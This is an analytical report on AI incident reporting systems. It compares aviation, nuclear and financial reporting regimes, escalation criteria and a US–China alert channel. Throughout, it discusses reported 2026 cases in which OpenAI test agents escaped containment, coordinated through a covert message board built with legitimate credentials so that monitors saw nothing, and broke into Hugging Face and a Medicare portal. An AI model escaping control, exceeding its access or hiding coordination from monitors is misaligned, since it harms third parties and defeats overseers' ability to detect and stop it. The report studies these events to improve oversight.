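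How a database classifies incidents also matters. An AI system wrote the summary and classification for OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor. It classed the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which is doubtful. One questionable entry doesn't show that the database is unreliable, but a researcher who counted attacks on critical infrastructure without reading the entries could get the wrong number. Databases should let companies and outside experts correct such labels.

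### Did people miss the signs or fail to act on them?

An early-warning system can fail because nobody detects the danger, or because the people who detect it do too little. Better sensors help only with the first problem. The table includes Tumbler Ridge, where the warning came in 2025 and the attack in 2026.

| Case | Did anyone detect it in time? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Yes, eight months before the attack | Acting |
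| Agents' message board before the Hugging Face breach | Yes, in May and again in June | Acting |
| The Hugging Face breach itself | OpenAI received no alert during the three days | Detecting |
| Medicare portal | No, and OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the agency | Both |
| German wiki | OpenAI probably knew by 21 June, about four weeks after the editing began | Both |
| PHP | Developers saw signs of one flaw in 2024 but couldn't agree on a repair | Acting |
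| GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability | Yes, before release | None apparent in detection or the first response |

The Hugging Face case shows that a company can leave weeks of lead time unused. According to OpenAI, an agent first tried to break out through Artifactory on 8 May, 64 days before the breach began on 11 July, while working on a spreadsheet task that was impossible without internet access. That attempt failed and would have been easy to overlook at the time. But a team noticed the message board in late May, about 46 days before the breach, and the June alert arrived 14 days before it. OpenAI needed only hours to stop the tests, so it had far more time than the lead-time condition requires.

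Most of these cases involve a failure to act, but detection may be at least as big a problem, because the table can't include incidents that nobody noticed. Independent researchers have repeatedly found activity by OpenAI's agents that the company had not announced, so there may well be more. Where they can, developers should still fix their procedures for acting on warnings before they work on detection, because they already have the warnings and a rule about who must respond costs much less than a new monitoring system.

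### How can a system notice a danger nobody expected?

People design tests and monitors around dangers they can describe. As an invented example, suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, 80 familiar and 20 new, and its monitors catch 95% of the familiar ones and 10% of the new ones. The company catches 78 incidents and misses four familiar ones and 18 new ones. If it tests its monitors only on familiar incidents, it will believe that they catch 95% of all incidents. A company that trains its monitors on past incidents could easily make this mistake. Catching every familiar incident would add four catches a year, while raising detection of new ones from 10% to 40% would add six.

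The message board at OpenAI was hard to detect because the agents built it with credentials the company had given them for installing software, and they didn't need to exploit any flaw. A security monitor looking for break-ins would have had nothing to report. The June alert came from a familiar sign, an agent scanning the network, and human responders then traced it to the board. An ordinary alarm can therefore lead to the discovery of a new danger if the people who respond look beyond the activity that triggered it.

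Open-ended reporting lets people describe something that fits no category. An employee might write that separate agents seem to be leaving each other messages, without having to decide whether this is a security breach. A website moderator or an outside researcher should be able to do the same. Reviewers could then compare odd reports that mean little individually.

Most odd events are harmless, so reviewers face the same base-rate problem as staff who look for violent users. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed wanted precise definitions, which reduce the number of useless reports but also exclude dangers that nobody has defined. A system could require reports about a short list of observable events and accept voluntary reports about anything else. Reviewers could add a new kind of event to the list once it had appeared several times. Mehta proposes a similar procedure,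 with a yearly review of the reporting form and a faster route for emergencies.

### What if nobody can act on the warning?

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), the director of CISA from 2021 to 2025 argues that signs of danger are often visible but nobody assembles them into a case for action. The article compares the incidents of 2026 with the intelligence reports before the attacks of 11 September 2001. It proposes a weekly council of AI developers and US security officials to identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of the latest signs and consider what to do if it were true. One senior White House official would receive its assessment and could order further government tests, organise an emergency response or alert the president.

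Giving one person responsibility would address the failure at OpenAI, where several groups each had some of the information but nobody was required to combine it. The comparison with famous disasters is less convincing as evidence, because people forget the many ignored warnings that didn't come true. A council that concentrated on the worst plausible explanation could easily overreact, so the proposal also requires it to set out the evidence against each explanation. But the proposal doesn't list the power to stop a company's tests, so the official might still depend on the developer's cooperation in an emergency.

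Authority is of little use without the capacity to respond. If open-source maintainers receive 21 reports a day and can patch three, doubling the number of reports will lead to almost no additional patches. A government would probably prevent more harm by paying engineers to write and check patches. A new warning can still help overloaded defenders if it is serious enough to put ahead of other work.

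Developers can also increase the lead time by delaying a release. In May, Anthropic had not yet released models as capable as Mythos Preview to the public because it believed no company had strong enough safeguards. This gave its partners more time to repair their software, but Anthropic expected many others to develop similar models soon. A delay protects people only until a rival releases a model with the same ability, so defenders need to know both what the first model can do and how far behind the rivals are.

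## What do reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity show?

Aviation and nuclear power have had reporting systems for decades, but governments and AI developers have little experience running them for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws lessons from nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

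### The nine-industry study

Wei and Heim used earlier articles to identify industries with well-established reporting, then hand-picked systems within each one. Their study is therefore a good guide to how established systems work, but it can't reliably show how often new ones fail. It compares systems on seven design choices, which the last column of the table illustrates with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a US programme for reporting near misses.

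| Design choice | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning about safety, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties or governments | Pilots and other aviation workers report to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or actual harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
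| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Information sharing |

Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. Mandatory reports usually go to regulators, because they can order changes or impose penalties. An agency without those powers can more easily win the trust of people who report voluntarily. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad.

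Near misses provide most of the material for learning. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, so a system that accepted only cases of major harm would have missed almost all of them. This supports GovAI's view that AI near misses are worth collecting. But near-miss systems in other industries tend to be voluntary, as the Frontier Model Forum prefers. Safety researchers also agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

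Fear of being identified is one of the main reasons people stay silent, and it persists even when reports are anonymous. But investigators cannot ask an anonymous reporter what happened next, so most mandatory systems for companies record who sent the report.

Vague rules help companies avoid reporting. When US car-safety rules were unclear about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, some denied that defects existed or claimed the defects were unrelated to safety. One later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified.

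### Near misses in aviation

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs ASRS but does not regulate airlines, and it removes details that would identify the pilot before it shares the lesson. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does regulate airlines, cannot use the report to punish anyone. The FAA also generally waives the fine or licence suspension for a violation that the pilot reports within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

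Pilots therefore gain something by reporting, and they can trust the recipient. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, and it has revealed hazards that no other source had recorded. This is good evidence that people learn from the reports, but it does not show how many accidents the reports have prevented, because flying has become safer for many other reasons.

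A reporting system for US railways modelled on ASRS, and also run by NASA, did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient is evidently not enough if companies see no benefit in joining.

### Warning other countries about a nuclear accident

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet authorities evacuated the nearest town about 36 hours later but did not warn other countries. On 28 April a nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive material from the reactor, and the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening. By then, neighbouring governments had lost two days they could have used to prepare to test food and advise the public.

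Countries responded five months later by adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A country must give notice if an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and threaten safety in another country. It must immediately tell the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and send further information as it becomes available. Each country must also keep a contact point available at all times. Notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary.

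Countries have a practical reason to comply with the convention, because their neighbours' detectors would probably reveal a large radioactive release anyway. Each country also wants others to warn it of their accidents. But serious accidents are too rare to show whether the convention has reduced harm, and it is meant to limit the consequences of accidents rather than prevent them.

Reporting inside a country can do more to prevent accidents. According to *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), US nuclear plants must notify their regulator of an incident within one to 24 hours, depending on its severity. In 2024 one operator reported that a secondary containment facility had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to new fire-safety rules in 1980, and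 the regulator stationed inspectors at every plant after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. These changes show that investigations can improve safety rules, but the regulator would have heard about such highly visible accidents even without a reporting requirement.

### Cyber and financial reports in stages

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks and other financial firms report a major computer incident in three stages:

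1. An initial notice is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm learns of it.
2. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notice.
3. A final report, including the root cause, is due within a month of the intermediate report.

The EU's code for AI incidents also works in stages, but its shortest deadline for a first report is two days.

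DORA also sets numerical thresholds for severity, including an effect on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, an effect on at least two EU countries, and a cost of more than €100,000 (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). Firms must count incidents with the same root cause together, so they can't avoid reporting a large problem by splitting it into small ones.

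Firms report because the law requires it and supervisors can penalise them if they don't. DORA is too new to show whether its reports reduce harm, but older American laws provide some evidence. In a study cited by Wei and Heim, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to report one.

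Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from mandatory reporting, and companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, but this drop is the most direct evidence from the three fields that mandatory reporting reduces harm.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

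An AI version of ASRS could not easily keep companies anonymous, because so few companies train frontier models. But ASRS takes reports from individuals, and an AI version could do the same. The OpenAI team that noticed agents using a message board in May 2026 could then have told an outside body. Because AI engineers mainly fear their employers, rather than a regulator that can suspend their licences as pilots do, an AI version would need different protections for people who report. These would have to include whistleblower protections that cover more staff than California's. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but they barely exist in the AI industry.

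AI models also change much faster than aircraft. A report about a fault in one model may be out of date by the time an agency has analysed it. Reports about test environments, stolen credentials and failed monitoring will stay useful longer, because a developer may use the same systems for its next model.

Severity is harder to measure in AI, which has no equivalent of a radiation reading or a count of bank customers. It isn't obvious how to compare a break-in to 41 of Hugging Face's servers with 20 unauthorised visa applications. US nuclear rules partly avoid this problem by listing events that operators must report, such as the activation of an emergency cooling system, whether or not anyone was in danger. This is a precedent for basing AI reports on observable acts.

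Secrecy is a greater obstacle. Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident from abroad, but nobody outside a company can observe what an unreleased model is doing unless it leaves traces elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers often see a danger first but have the least incentive to report it, while the people who could assess the harm may not know what caused it. Governments therefore have a stronger case for requiring reports in AI than in fields where outsiders can detect an accident themselves.

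Some AI incidents are deliberate attacks. Aviation reporting systems don't protect people who commit deliberate violations, but an AI developer that reports a user's attack is usually not the attacker. A law could protect a developer that reports promptly without protecting the user. Officials would also have to restrict access to the details of a working attack, as security staff do with software flaws.

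### A national-security incident regime

Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, bases a proposal for AI on the US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it did no harm.

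For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help someone without cybersecurity training intercept communications in critical infrastructure. If the developer later found the model helping a user carry out such an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate the emergency response, examine the model and the developer's records, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Current state laws don't cover an event like this unless it causes serious harm or involves deception by the model.

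The most serious objection is that the rule rewards companies for claiming as little as possible. A developer that made 30 precise claims would probably have to report more often than one that made three vague ones. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case in advance and require at least broad claims, such as a statement that a model "does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk".

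But broad claims bring back the uncertainty the proposal was meant to remove. Ortega criticises the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard because staff on call may not know whether an event "could plausibly" cause serious harm. They may find it just as hard to decide whether a risk has become "unacceptable". The agency could instead publish specific claims that every developer must either support with evidence or admit it cannot support.

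The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have covered OpenAI's research models, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write similar cases for internal use, and the events of 2026 are a good reason to require this.

### When should an AI incident be escalated between countries?

Gomez and colleagues designed criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. Officials would work through eight questions:

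1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is this type of incident excluded, for example because existing rules leave out military uses?
3. Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these triggers immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, officials assess them together.
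5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The three possible results are "escalate", which means countries need to coordinate their response; "alert", which means they should share information or offer help; and "discard", which means no international response is needed. An incident is escalated if it meets the third criterion, or if it causes severe harm and needs cross-border containment. A revealing near miss normally leads to an alert.

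The third criterion is based on the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. The fourth resembles DORA's rule about related incidents. The framework applies whether or not anyone intended the harm, because officials rarely know the intent at the start.

The researchers then tried the criteria on ten documented incidents.

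| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese state-sponsored hackers' use of Claude; sexualised images made with Grok without the subjects' consent; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian-linked websites that planted disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
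| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets; OpenAI's failure to report the Tumbler Ridge account |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. The images and the psychological harm were harder to classify because each consisted of many small cases. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour. The paper escalates both incidents after adding up the individual cases, but reports that neither reached Level 4 in any single category of harm. Under a strict reading of the paper's rule, neither should have been escalated on severity, so both results depend heavily on the assessors' judgement.

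For continuing harms like these, Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. If regulators required a report when the rate rose by one-fifth, the threshold would be 0.084%, or about 672,000 people. Companies have not yet agreed on how to count such cases, and they would have to do so first.

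The paper discarded the Tumbler Ridge case at the first question because it treated ChatGPT as a way to detect the attacker, not as a cause of the attack. Mother Jones has since reported that ChatGPT helped the attacker with weapons. If that is right, officials would have to consider the other questions, although the case might still not need an international response.

The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of the paper's criteria because it happened after the paper appeared. OpenAI's agents caused the breach and it was not military, so the result depends on the third criterion. The agents left their test environment and spent three days breaking into another company while OpenAI received no alert. That looks like a loss of control, so officials should have escalated the breach immediately.

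An official could reasonably disagree, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it found them. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it would probably not reach Level 4. But it revealed a failure that affected other developers and users of Artifactory in other countries, so the near-miss criterion would lead to an alert. Two officials could apply the same criteria and get different answers unless the framework defined "loss of control" more precisely.

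In hindsight, an alert would probably have been enough, because OpenAI had blocked the test by the end of 20 July. Other governments mainly needed to know to check their own systems. An OpenAI agent had already entered Australia's Medicare portal in June, and an alert on 20 July would have reached Australia 52 days before OpenAI's email. Officials would still have had to find the intrusion in their logs.

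### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York. He described a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). The proposal left out the dispute over exports of advanced chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

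The two governments announced an agreement less than a week later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical. In both, the governments promise talks on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "SI" where China's State Council wrote "AI", and scheduled the next talks "by" November rather than "in" November. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

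Bessent added on 10 November that the countries would alert each other to serious incidents, and that the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A channel could help prevent one if, for example, an American company's test agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems and Chinese officials mistook this for a state attack. The US government could quickly explain what had happened and help China stop the agent, although China would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

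Bessent gave no start date. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

President Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen that month and then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent also said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By late November neither government appeared to have announced any use of the incident channel, though they could have used it privately.

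Experts disagree about what should trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's test but not Chan's if it crossed from one country to the other.

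The United States and China could adopt the nuclear convention's round-the-clock contacts and short initial notice without agreeing on broader AI policy. Triolo adds that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal requirement to do so. The Chinese rule that Wei and Heim describe requires companies to report "illegal content", which may not cover a break-in by an AI agent. Without such requirements in both countries, either government could learn of an incident too late to warn the other.
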